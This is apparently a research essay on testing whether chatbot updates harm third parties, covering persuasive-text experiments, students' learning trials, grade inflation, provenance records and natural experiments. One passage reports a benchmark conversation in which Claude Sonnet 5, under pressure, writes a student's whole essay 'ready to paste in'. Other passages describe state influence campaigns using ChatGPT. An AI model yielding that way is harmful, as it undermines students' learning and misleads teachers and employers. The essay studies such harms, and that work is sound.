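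The second stage changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the first, a modest effect. The third added almost nothing (0.03), and GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral ones did. In this study, imitating persuasive examples helped and learning from preferences did not, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that imitation did little and a reward model helped.

The two experiments used different data, methods and formats, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their experiment, and with about 175 people per group, it could have missed a small gain from the third stage. Still, a developer evidently can't tell from the type of training whether an update will be more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues measured only attitude change, so their results don't show whether the more persuasive texts were also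 less true.

### A recipient test for a new version

To combine the best parts of these experiments, a developer can give the old and new versions of a model the same few hundred realistic requests for persuasive text, such as fundraising letters, product pitches and emails to residents. Each request should come with a short file of facts, so that a checker can see what the model added or changed. The mix of requests matters too, because in the study by Röttger and colleagues, distortion was about twice as large when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons to work from as when it rewrote a full paragraph.

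Ideally, the writers who request the drafts would edit them and choose whether to send them. Since writers rarely changed much, using unedited drafts is a reasonable way to save money. The developer should still record which version the writers prefer, because the aim is to find cases where their preference and the readers' interests diverge.

The readers must not know which version wrote a text. Each reader can see texts from both versions, as long as every text is on a different topic and the order is random.

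Readers give their opinion before and after each text. The developer scores a change as positive if it moves toward the text's position, since otherwise successful arguments for and against a proposal would cancel out. One of the texts should be an off-topic control, such as the passages about coral reefs and lighthouses that Röttger and colleagues used. People's answers can shift just because they are asked twice, and the control measures that shift.

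Readers should also answer a few factual questions. For the housing estate, the developer could ask how much traffic the council expects. Suppose 12% of people who read the control text wrongly say the council expects traffic to double, compared with 15% of those who read the old version's email and 24% of those who read the new one's. If all ten thousand residents read the email and responded like the test readers, the new version would leave 900 more of them with a false belief than the old one would. Counting false beliefs measures harm more directly than measuring a shift in opinion, and none of the experiments above used it as their main result.

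A checker also goes through the texts claim by claim. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the claims and GPT-4o with web search score each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Those scores correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers' ratings, which is good enough for comparing averages, though people should still review a sample from each version. The developer should report both the number of false claims per text and the share of claims that are false. It should separately count deceptive tactics that contain no false statement, such as an invented deadline for donations or a quotation cut to change its meaning.

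An update is a regression on these measures if it leaves readers with more false beliefs, even if it changes no more minds than before and the writers like it. Changing more minds is not a regression if the text contains no more false claims or deceptive tactics.

### What the test costs and what it misses

The sample-size formula for release tests needs only a small change, with the variance of opinion shifts replacing the variance of pass-or-fail results. Suppose those shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between versions:

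n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 15² ÷ 1² ≈ 3,530 readings per version

If each reader sees two texts from each version, this takes about 1,770 readers. At $4 each for pay and fees, they would cost about $7,000, plus staff time and fact-checkers. The factual questions may need fewer or more readings, depending on the size of the change to be detected. Detecting a rise in false beliefs from 15% to 24% would take about 300 readings per version, while detecting a rise from 15% to 17% would take about 5,300.

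Adding readers doesn't make up for testing too few texts, just as repeating a few prompts doesn't make up for having too few in a release test. Röttger and colleagues used 400 AI-assisted paragraphs in their persuasion study. They collected data from all 7,996 readers in eight days, so recruitment need not delay a major release for long.

Checking claims is mostly automatic, so it could run on every update. Tests with human readers could be reserved for major releases and for updates that change the number or accuracy of claims. Simulated readers could help choose which texts to test, but El and Zou's results shifted when they changed the simulated audience, which is a good reason not to replace human readers with simulated ones.

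Tests with paid readers overstate the effect of a single message because paid readers read what the researcher gives them, whereas most residents will probably delete the email. Dalmiere and colleagues told participants to spend at least 45 seconds on each text, which few recipients of a campaign email would do. But a campaigner can send ten messages, choose the most receptive audience or use a chatbot instead of an email. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so a test of written messages would understate what a campaign's chatbot can do.

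Effects also fade. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial change in opinion. A follow-up survey would show whether false beliefs last longer, but its results would arrive only after many model updates had been released.

Researchers also can't ethically leave people with dangerous beliefs about medicine to see what happens, and they have to correct any false claims afterwards, so the test works best on claims with low stakes. Its results provide little evidence about countries it didn't cover, since Akbulut and colleagues found differences between Britain, the United States and India.

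### Influence campaigns and ordinary emails

Developers catch some real-world persuasive misuse. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Russian operators appear to have secretly controlled a supposed Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center. During protests in Bolivia, they released a fake audio clip in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government had to deny it. An Iranian group invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

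OpenAI rated the impact of the Russian campaign at 5 out of 6 and the Iranian one at 4, while most campaigns it tracks score 1 or 2. Fact-checks and official denials, which contributed to the high ratings, show that a story spread, but not how many people believed it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) points out that it remains unclear whether campaigns like these influence public opinion.

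Much of the evidence about the Russian group came from its office work. The operators used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and Johnson says discussions of wages, hiring and firing led OpenAI to conclude that they probably ran the think tank. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to write campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that local employees produced much of what the think tank published, apparently without knowing who they worked for.

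Other campaigns have left similar traces. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts used to request code for automating logins and managing interactions across several social media platforms. The platforms can look for the resulting activity, such as groups of accounts posting the same links at the same time. Neither the AI companies nor the platforms see everything, because campaigns usually spread across several services and, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes, sometimes use more than one company's models.

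These investigations are valuable, but they can't show whether an update made ChatGPT's persuasive text more misleading, because the number of campaigns OpenAI finds depends on how careless the operators are and how hard its investigators look. If a new version started inventing statistics in every fundraising letter, that number wouldn't change.

The campaigner against the housing estate leaves none of these traces. The request involves no fake accounts or automated logins, and it looks like many other requests for help with an email. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics that hide who is behind them or what those people want. The campaigner signs the email with a real name and openly opposes the estate, so the email falls outside that definition even though its traffic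 figure is false.

As with insecure code, OpenAI could see the draft but not how it was used, and residents who believe the figure have no reason to complain. Fact-checkers and advertising regulators may catch a false claim in a national campaign, but they are unlikely to see an email sent to one village.

The developer can at least check the drafts. Where its privacy rules allow, it could randomly sample persuasive texts from just before and just after an update and count the false claims in each. The sample would cover requests people really make, including routine local ones that a test designer might not think of. The count would still miss false claims that can't be checked against public sources, and it could include errors that users corrected before sending, as the campaigner may have done with the traffic figure.

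## Checking whether academic work still shows learning

A teacher who reads an essay has to judge the student who handed it in, whereas the residents who read the campaigner's email only have to judge a claim about traffic. If a chatbot wrote the essay, the teacher learns very little about the student.

The student may learn less as a result, and teachers, employers and later clients may overestimate what the student can do. That overestimate is also unfair to classmates graded on the same scale.

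Either harm can occur without the other. A student who already knows the topic loses little by having a chatbot write the essay, but the essay no longer shows what the student knows. A student who copies a chatbot's answers during practice and then fails a supervised exam has learned less, but anyone who sees the exam mark can tell.

### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how generative AI affects learning in nearly 1,000 high school students. According to PsyPost, the students came from about fifty mathematics classrooms at one large school in Turkey, and the experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023.

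Students first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group could also use a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. Another group had a tutoring version of the same model, whose instructions drew on teachers' guidance and included a rule to withhold answers. The control group had no chatbot. Everyone then took an exam on the same material without any help.

In practice, students using the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those using the tutoring version scored 127% higher. On the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the tutoring group scored about the same as it. So even with the tutoring version, a teacher could not infer from higher practice scores that students would do better on the exam.

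The Hechinger Report says that students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and that those who used the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, although they hadn't. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, adds that even high achievers were too optimistic. A thumbs up from any of these students would have been sincere, but it would not have measured how much they had learned.

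### What later trials found

In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched a repository of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 that met their standard for strong causal evidence. The repository consists mostly of preprints, so they may have missed some good journal articles. They conclude that chatbots help more when students use them to understand material than to produce work, but that neither use has consistent effects.

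Some newer results are encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in a supervised room, with or without AI. The AI group did better on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and still had a smaller advantage a week later. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching for information, which may be why they learned more.

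The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use it, and those who had it write may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

Walker and colleagues summarise several other trials that differ in size and result:

| Students | What they used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,423 in Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 | Gemini's guided learning mode in half their maths lessons for eight weeks | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
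| 6,997 in the US, grades 6–8 | An AI tutor inside a maths practice program | No overall gain on a delayed test |
| 85 Brazilian undergraduates | ChatGPT, without guidance, to prepare a presentation | Less preparation time, lower scores on a surprise test 45 days later |
| 344 in England, aged 14–15 | A chatbot, note-taking or both to study two texts | Chatbot alone gave the worst comprehension and retention |

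Google's learning team helped run the Sierra Leone trial, and teachers set the goals and led class discussions, so the result may not carry over to a teenager using a chatbot alone. The English trial is the most relevant to ratings, because the students preferred the chatbot to taking notes and found it more helpful.

Students do not always learn more when a chatbot gives hints instead of answers. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. One possible reason for the difference from the Turkish experiment is that the Turkish tutor relied on guidance from teachers, whereas the AI in the American trial had to come up with the hints itself.

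Going by the review's summaries, none of the 52 papers compares an old and a new version of the same chatbot. The papers show that design can change how much people learn, but a developer would have to run its own trial to find out whether a particular update did.

### Whether grades still carry information

If chatbots do students' homework, grades should rise most in courses with a lot of work that chatbots can do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) looked for this pattern in more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses whose tasks were all writing and coding than in courses with no such tasks.

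Few courses are at either extreme. In the average course, writing and coding made up 24% of the tasks, which implies an effect of about three points. The actual share of A grades rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025.

Grades rose mainly in courses where homework counted for a lot. In courses where it counted for less than the median, the estimated effect of exposure to AI was under two points and could have been chance. In courses above the median, the effect was 16 points larger. If chatbots had mainly taught students to write better, grades should also have risen in courses that rely on supervised exams.

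Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found much less at the University of Michigan. They compared courses by how much of the grade came from work done out of the instructor's sight, such as essays and take-home exams. The pandemic had already changed teaching and grading, and nobody knows how much of that change had worn off when ChatGPT arrived. They estimate that average grades in courses graded entirely on unobserved work rose by 0.01 points on a 4-point scale if the change had all worn off, and by 0.07 points if it had all persisted. They can rule out a rise of more than about 0.11 points, which is less than half the step from a B− to a B.

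The results at the two universities are closer than they look. In Michigan, the chance of getting an A rose by 11 percentage points under one assumption about the pandemic and by 3 under the other, but only the larger increase was statistically significant. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues say most of their estimates are statistically indistinguishable from those in Texas and an earlier Israeli study, and that the main disagreement is over whether effects of this size matter.

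Average grades aren't the best measure of what employers lose, because if every student's grade rose by the same amount, employers could still tell the stronger graduates from the weaker ones in the same year. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore checked whether grades still track students' scores on college entrance tests. Before the pandemic, each extra 100 points on the SAT was associated with a grade 0.21 points higher. This link has since weakened overall, but not detectably more in courses exposed to AI than in others.

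That is somewhat reassuring, but an entrance test measures how strong a student was at 17. If strong students used chatbots to get their usual A's and learned nothing in the course, the link between test scores and grades would look the same.

Chatbots can weaken other signals in the same way. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for jobs. Before chatbots, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their letters to the job, because doing so took effort, but this stopped after chatbots arrived. In a simulation where letters no longer revealed anything about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The able applicants who lose out are third parties, even if they never use a chatbot.

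### Testing whether a version does the student's work

The easiest check is to test how the chatbot responds to students before it is released. The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, from October 2026, is one attempt at this. An AI model plays a user in a conversation of up to six turns, following a scenario that specifies when to push harder. Another model classifies whether the chatbot showed a particular behaviour. The benchmark counts guiding a student towards a solution as helpful and completing the task without any teaching as harmful.

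Learning was the weakest of the 14 areas tested. The ten models showed the helpful behaviour in 45.9% of conversations designed to look for it and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3%. They were also 27 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps for a teenager to try alone than for an adult.

In one conversation, a simulated university student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The chatbot first asked for the student's own ideas. When the student pressed, it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay, which it described as "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations. This conversation would have passed a test for invented citations, and the student would presumably have been very happy with the help.

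These scores come from simulated users who were trying to make the chatbot fail, so they don't show how often it fails in ordinary use. Experts agreed with the AI judge in 83% of the cases they reviewed. ImpactBench compares ten different models, but a developer needs to compare a new version of one model with the old version.

A developer could give the old and new versions of a chatbot the same few thousand requests from simulated students and count how often each produces work that is ready to submit. The developer should also record how many times the student has to ask, since a version that does the work on the second request isn't much better than one that does it on the first. Some of the requests should come from people who aren't trying to learn, such as a manager who needs a memo by noon. Without such requests, the test would reward a new version that is worse because it gives the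 manager a lesson in memo writing instead of the memo.

The count measures behaviour, and the trial with immediate answers shows that behaviour which looks bad for learning can help it. If the count changes a lot, the developer has to test some students.

### Testing students without the chatbot

The developer can randomly assign students to practise with the old or the new version of the chatbot, then test them without it on the same day and again a few weeks later. The students shouldn't know which version they have. A third group that practises without a chatbot would show whether both versions harm learning, but it isn't needed to detect whether the new version is worse than the old one.

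The main obstacle is the number of students. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in test scores, the developer needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570 students per version

Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 390 students per version. Contractor and Reyes had 211 students in all, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.4. A difference of that size is larger than the whole benefit in Sierra Leone, and two versions of one chatbot will usually differ by much less than a chatbot differs from no chatbot. Testing students on the same material beforehand would reduce the number needed, because the developer could subtract what each student already knew. Assigning whole classes to one version would increase it, because classmates share a teacher.

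The same experiment can measure how much the work misleads other people. After the practice, each student writes an essay with the assigned version. Teachers who don't know about the versions read the essays and predict each student's score on the test without AI. Suppose they overestimate scores by an average of 6 points out of 100 for students who used the old version and 15 points for students who used the new one. Then the new version makes essays more misleading, even if both groups learned equally well. Employers could do the same with writing samples from job applicants.

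### The gap between homework and exams

Schools already have some of the data for a slower check. If chatbots do the homework, homework marks should rise while marks in supervised exams stay the same or fall. Here is an invented example for one course, with marks out of 100:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 78 | 90 | +12 |
| Supervised exam | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Gap | 8 | 24 | +16 |

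The 12-point rise in homework marks suggests that they now overstate what students can do, and the 4-point drop in exam marks suggests that students have learned less. The 24-point gap alone wouldn't show that drop, because it could also come from homework at 94 and exams at 70. In that case, students would have learned as much as before and only the homework marks would have become misleading.

The gap between homework and exam marks can widen for many reasons unrelated to chatbots. The exam may have been harder, or the homework easier. A new teaching assistant may be marking homework generously. Weaker students may have joined the course, and they would pull down exam marks more than homework marks if friends helped them with the homework. The exam may have moved back into a hall after years online. Even if students did start using chatbots more, the cause may have been a price cut or another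 company's product rather than the update the developer is worried about.

The size of the gap in a single year is even less informative. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) describes a Python course with 41 students in which homework averaged 88.7, about 26 points above the supervised exam. The instructor allowed AI for homework, so it probably contributed to the gap. But homework is often easier than exams, and students scored higher on unsupervised tests before chatbots too. In a 2020 study, scores were 10 to 20 points higher without webcam monitoring than with it.

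In the spring of 2026, students in an economics course at Brown University took an unsupervised midterm at home and a supervised final. The average for the 59 who finished the course fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final, and the professor concluded that at least 50 of the original 86 students had used AI improperly.

Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, found a more telling number than the 47-point drop. The correlation between a student's two scores was 0.06, so doing well on the midterm said almost nothing about how a student would do on the final. If the final had merely been harder or more stressful, they estimate that the correlation would have been between 0.4 and 0.7. (This is Chad Topaz, not the Maxim Topaz who audited invented references.)

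Scores on the two exams were almost unrelated. AI use would explain that, but so would a final that tested very different skills. Topaz and Bahl say the scores can't show which explanation is right or how many students used AI, and don't justify punishing anyone. Still, schools should track the correlation as well as the gap. A low correlation means homework no longer distinguishes between students, which is what hurts honest classmates and employers.

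The best way to test the innocent explanations is to compare topics within one course. Suppose students in the invented course also do homework on graphs, where they drag points around the screen and can't easily paste the question into a chatbot. On those topics, homework rises from 78 to 81 and exams fall from 70 to 68, so the gap grows by 5 points. A weaker class or a stricter exam hall would presumably affect both kinds of topic, which leaves 11 of the 16 points to explain, nine from the larger rise in homework scores and two from the larger fall in exam scores.

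*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, to compare word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% for high school students and 9% for middle school students, with no detectable change in grade 5.

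They then looked at a placement test that students take before their first college mathematics course. The odds of getting a word problem right, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% when somebody supervised the test and rose by 85% when nobody did. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if students originally got 60% of word problems right, these changes would mean about 53% with supervision and 74% without it.

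It is hard to think of an explanation other than AI for why the two results moved in opposite directions. The size of the drop is much less certain, because the supervised result is based on 6,698 answers and is compatible with anything from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The students whose study time fell aren't the ones who took the placement test, and the data don't show who used AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

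The percentages above are based on the assumption that the change built up steadily from quarter to quarter. Rismanchian and colleagues also estimated the difference in study time separately for each quarter, which could reveal a jump. But several new models can come out in one quarter. A school or testing company could date a jump more closely by reporting the gap between homework and exams every month. But the comparison will get harder as AI agents learn to operate the graphs themselves.

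A version can also get worse without widening the gap. If the old chatbot already earned 95 on every assignment, the new one can barely raise the homework mark, even if it leads twice as many students to stop trying, and the harm would show only in the exam mark.

### Why AI-text detectors don't settle the question

AI-text detectors are programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a passage. They would be a convenient substitute for this testing if they worked well and measured whether students had learned.

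AI-writing detectors have become more accurate. In a 2023 test reviewed by Topaz and Bahl, 14 detectors were right less than 80% of the time overall. They mistook about a fifth of AI passages for human writing, and about half when someone had edited or paraphrased the text. In another 2023 test, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders.

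A 2026 test of four detectors found that false accusations were rare, and one detector did well even on disguised AI text. The researchers still advised against using a detector as the only evidence in a serious case. Of the 160 documents they tested, 40 were entirely human. A detector that made no mistakes on those 40 could still have a false alarm rate of up to 7%. At that rate, dozens of students in a large first-year course would be wrongly accused.

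Even a perfect detector would show only whether a chatbot wrote the text, not whether the student learned the subject. It would flag a student who understood the subject but had a chatbot tidy the prose, and pass one who reworded a chatbot's argument by hand. Contractor and Reyes found lasting gains among students who used AI to explain the topic, and those students' essays might contain no AI text.

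Detectors are also a poor way to compare two versions of a chatbot. If the new version writes more like a person, the number of flagged essays will fall, and a school may conclude that its students have gone back to doing their own work.

### School bans as a comparison

In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, Education Week reported. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Researchers could use the bans as a natural experiment, comparing supervised test scores before and after the bans in these districts with scores in similar districts that still allow chatbots.

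Los Angeles is probably a better place to look than New York, whose ban leaves out high school students. In the ALEKS data, study time changed most among high school students and hardly at all among the youngest pupils. A small difference in New York might only mean that its ban covers the children who were using chatbots least.

The comparison will be rough in either city, because pupils can still use a chatbot at home and a district that bans AI may change its teaching in other ways at the same time. If supervised scores rose in Los Angeles, that would be evidence that chatbots had been harming learning there. But because the comparison covers every chatbot at once, it wouldn't show which company's model was responsible or whether a recent update had made things worse.

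## Tying harm seen in the world to one model update

A rising field count can look like good evidence that an update made a chatbot worse, but the count depends on much more than the model:

harms reaching others = uses × rate of harmful output × share not caught

For insecure login pages, these are the number of pages people request, the share with a security flaw, and the share of flawed pages that nobody fixes before customers use them. Here is an invented example for one month before an update and one month after it:

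| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Login pages written | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Share with a flaw | 10% | 9% |
| Share of flawed pages not caught | 30% | 50% |
| Flawed pages reaching customers | 3,000 | 9,000 |

The harm triples even though the new version writes safer code, because people use it twice as much and check its work less. A regression can also leave the amount of harm unchanged. If reviewers had become stricter and let only 20% of flawed pages through, the old version's flaw rate could have risen from 10% to 15% and the total would still have been 3,000.

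The factors aren't fully separate, since an update that makes code look tidier may also make people check it less.

Growth in a model's use can outweigh every other influence on the amount of harm traced to it. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) studied commits (saved changes to a program) in 1,226 established open-source projects. The share of commits signed by the coding agent Claude Code rose from 0.3% to 10.8% in little more than a year. If the flaw rate and the total number of commits had stayed the same, flaws traced to Claude Code would still have risen about 36-fold.

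Invented citations may be a real case of harm rising while models improved. In scientific papers, they began rising most steeply in mid-2024, around the time OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that did best in the legal tests by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research assistants may explain why the rise came so long after ChatGPT's release. The legal results may not apply to scientific citations, and publication delays make the timing uncertain. Still, anyone who blamed the rise on the newest ChatGPT model could easily have blamed the one that did best in those tests.

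### Records that name the version

A provenance record is attached to a piece of work and shows which tool and version helped make it. With good records, a researcher could remove the effect of growing use by dividing the number of flaws from each version by the number of programs it wrote.

Claude Code comes close to providing this. By default, it ends its commit messages with a line crediting a named model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, as co-author, according to Anthropic's documentation. VelvetShark's *How to stop Claude Code from adding itself as co-author* explains that in cloud or remote-control sessions, it also adds a link to the session. That link could connect a flaw found in public code to the developer's own log of how the code was written. But the guide also shows users how to remove both the credit and the link with a single setting, for instance to follow an employer's rules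 about contributions.

When an agent does sign a commit, the signature is usually right. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) checked 500 commits it had classified as agents' work from such signs, and all 500 classifications were correct. But a signature doesn't prove that the agent wrote the faulty line. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of the accepted Claude Code contributions had undergone further changes.

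Missing records are a bigger problem. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories. They combined two kinds of evidence and found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to the autumn of 2025. Searching only for Anthropic's bot account, the kind of signal most adoption studies rely on, would have found 28,154 of them (3.3%).

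In the December 2024 data, Cursor's settings files appeared in 28,909 projects, but the search found no commits attributed to Cursor. OpenAI's Codex appears mostly in pull requests, which are proposals to change a project, and hardly ever in commits. A researcher who counted settings files or pull requests instead of commits could therefore rank the same tools in a different order.

Records of which code an AI helped write can also be wrong. In April 2026, Microsoft changed a default setting in VS Code, a popular code editor, so that it credited the AI assistant Copilot as co-author of users' commits. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot* reports that the company issued no release note and that the credit appeared even on code people had written without Copilot. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* reports that Microsoft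 made the credit optional again after complaints. A count of flaws in code credited to Copilot could have risen that spring and fallen again without any change in the model.

Software can't reliably identify agents' commits when the signatures are missing. Horikawa and colleagues took 2.7 million commits, 5.9% of them from agents, removed the signatures, and trained detectors to find the agents' commits. The most precise detector missed about half of them, and only 33% of the commits it flagged came from agents. The detectors relied mainly on the length of the commit message. Claude Code typically wrote 73 words to describe a change, compared with 10 for people in the same projects. Telling two versions of Claude Code apart would presumably be even harder.

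A watermark hides a record of a text's origin in the text itself. Google applies one called SynthID to text from Gemini. It slightly favours some words over others according to a secret key, and a program with the key can check for the pattern. This works less well where there are few alternative words, as in short factual answers and often in code. Thorough rewriting or translation also weakens the pattern. To distinguish two versions of a model, the developer would need to give each its own key.

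### Keeping some users on the old version

A developer can release an update to most users and keep a random group on the old version. Both groups go through the same holidays, news and growth in chatbots' popularity, so the developer can subtract the change in the old-version group from the change in the new-version group. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

Leaving out the comparison group can lead to a large error. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) examined a website that had optimised some of its pages to attract visitors from ChatGPT. Visits to those pages grew 6.1-fold in four months, but visits to the other pages also grew 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was sending more people. Relative to the other pages, visits to the optimised pages grew only 1.75-fold.

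*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used a staggered release on Change.org, a petition website. In 2023 the site fully launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before it reached Australia. Compared with Australian petitions, the median petition in the first three countries became 54 words longer, from 110, and 1.5 school grades harder to read. Petitions also became more alike.

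Independent raters thought the petitions written with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive on average, but the release apparently didn't improve the organisers' results. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

This is strong evidence about the effects of access to the tool, but the researchers couldn't reliably tell who had used it. They also had to exclude 26 weeks in which Change.org was testing the tool on some users, because they didn't know which users had it. The method assumes that petitions in the different countries would have followed the same trend without the tool, as they had before it arrived.

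A chatbot developer would know exactly which users had which version, but it doesn't see what happens to most of its chatbot's output. Change.org, by contrast, hosts both the petitions and the responses to them. The developer could keep a tenth of its users on the old version for a year and still not know which users had published an insecure website. Harm can also spread between the groups, for example when someone on the old version copies an invented citation from a paper written with the new one.

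### Changes with a known date

Without a comparison group, a researcher can look for a jump at the date of a change, often the date a project started using an AI agent. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found 13.3% more bug-fixing commits immediately after open-source projects adopted AI, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the paper found no sign of a broad decline in code quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites a study that compared projects adopting agents at different times and found about 18% more code warnings and 39% higher complexity.

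Teams choose when to adopt an agent, which makes such results hard to interpret. A team might adopt one because it is about to build something large and complicated, in which case the warnings would have increased anyway. The date of a model update is better in this respect, since users don't choose it, but the difference between two versions is probably much smaller than the difference between using an agent and not using one.

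Outages also come at times users don't choose. Lin Pengkai and colleagues at Singapore Management University identified eight major ChatGPT outages during US stock-market hours between February and August 2023, lasting two hours on average. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that trading volume fell by roughly 10%. The drop began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information, not to place orders. A separate analysis by He, *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that small investors' trading fell by 5.6% during outages, with no significant effect in a placebo test.

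Outages can also help separate the effects of different companies' chatbots, because the chatbots don't all fail at once. LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* describes a 2026 paper that used outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But the method only works for effects that appear within hours, such as changes in trading. It wouldn't detect insecure login pages or invented citations, which remain in place during an outage. An outage also disables whichever version is running, so isolating an update would require comparing outages before and after it, and eight outages in six months would provide little data for that.

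### When a country blocks the chatbot

Bans last longer. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data on more than 36,000 programmers to compare GitHub activity in Italy with activity in Austria, France and Spain.

Less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban. The quality of their work also improved, as measured partly by how often project owners accepted their changes. A project owner's decision is closer to a third party's judgement than a user's thumbs up is. Experienced programmers did slightly fewer routine tasks, such as fixing bugs.

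The evidence that ChatGPT had been making beginners' code worse for everyone else is thin. The researchers could use data from only four working days after the ban because Easter was approaching. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, and many could get around the block. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasised a short-lived fall in output, which it attributed to Italians looking for ways to reach ChatGPT. It also estimated the ban's effect on the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is.

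Italy's ban, like a school ban, couldn't isolate the effect of an update. If it had begun a week after a new version came out, beginners' work might have improved just as much whether the update was harmless or very harmful.

### Words that date a text

Chatbots overuse certain words, so a sudden increase in those words can suggest when people started using a particular tool. On Change.org, the most common verbs in petition titles had been short ones like "stop" and "let". After an AI writing tool became available there, "implement" and "establish" became much more common. Corpus and colleagues built a classifier to recognize the tool's style and estimated that it had written more than half of the petitions from people with access to it.

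That was an unusually easy case, with one model, one set of instructions and a known launch date. Other cases can be harder because people pick up chatbots' vocabulary. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in speech after its release. If people adopt a model's favoured words, those words become weaker evidence of that model's involvement.

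The tools' output also changes over time. In the study by Horikawa and colleagues, a vocabulary-based detector trained on commits from June 2025 initially had a 73% chance of ranking a random Claude Code commit above a random human one. By August 2026 this had fallen to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A different detector got much worse at recognising Copilot's commits between July 2025 and May 2026, then mostly recovered without retraining. A likely reason is that Copilot's messages temporarily included the standard line "Initial plan" less often. A researcher using that detector to estimate Copilot's share of flaws might have wrongly reported that the share fell and then rose.

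A developer could do better, because it can generate as much text as it likes from each version and look for phrases that only the new one uses. But these phrases would give only a rough estimate of the share of texts written with the new version, and people would edit some of the phrases out.

### How dilution lengthens the wait

Suppose researchers trace 60 software vulnerabilities a month to AI tools, about twice what the Vibe Security Radar found in March 2026. One developer then releases an update that makes flaws 20% more common in its model's code. If all 60 flaws come from that model's code, the count rises to 72. If only a quarter do, the other 45 dilute the update's effect, and the count rises only to 63.

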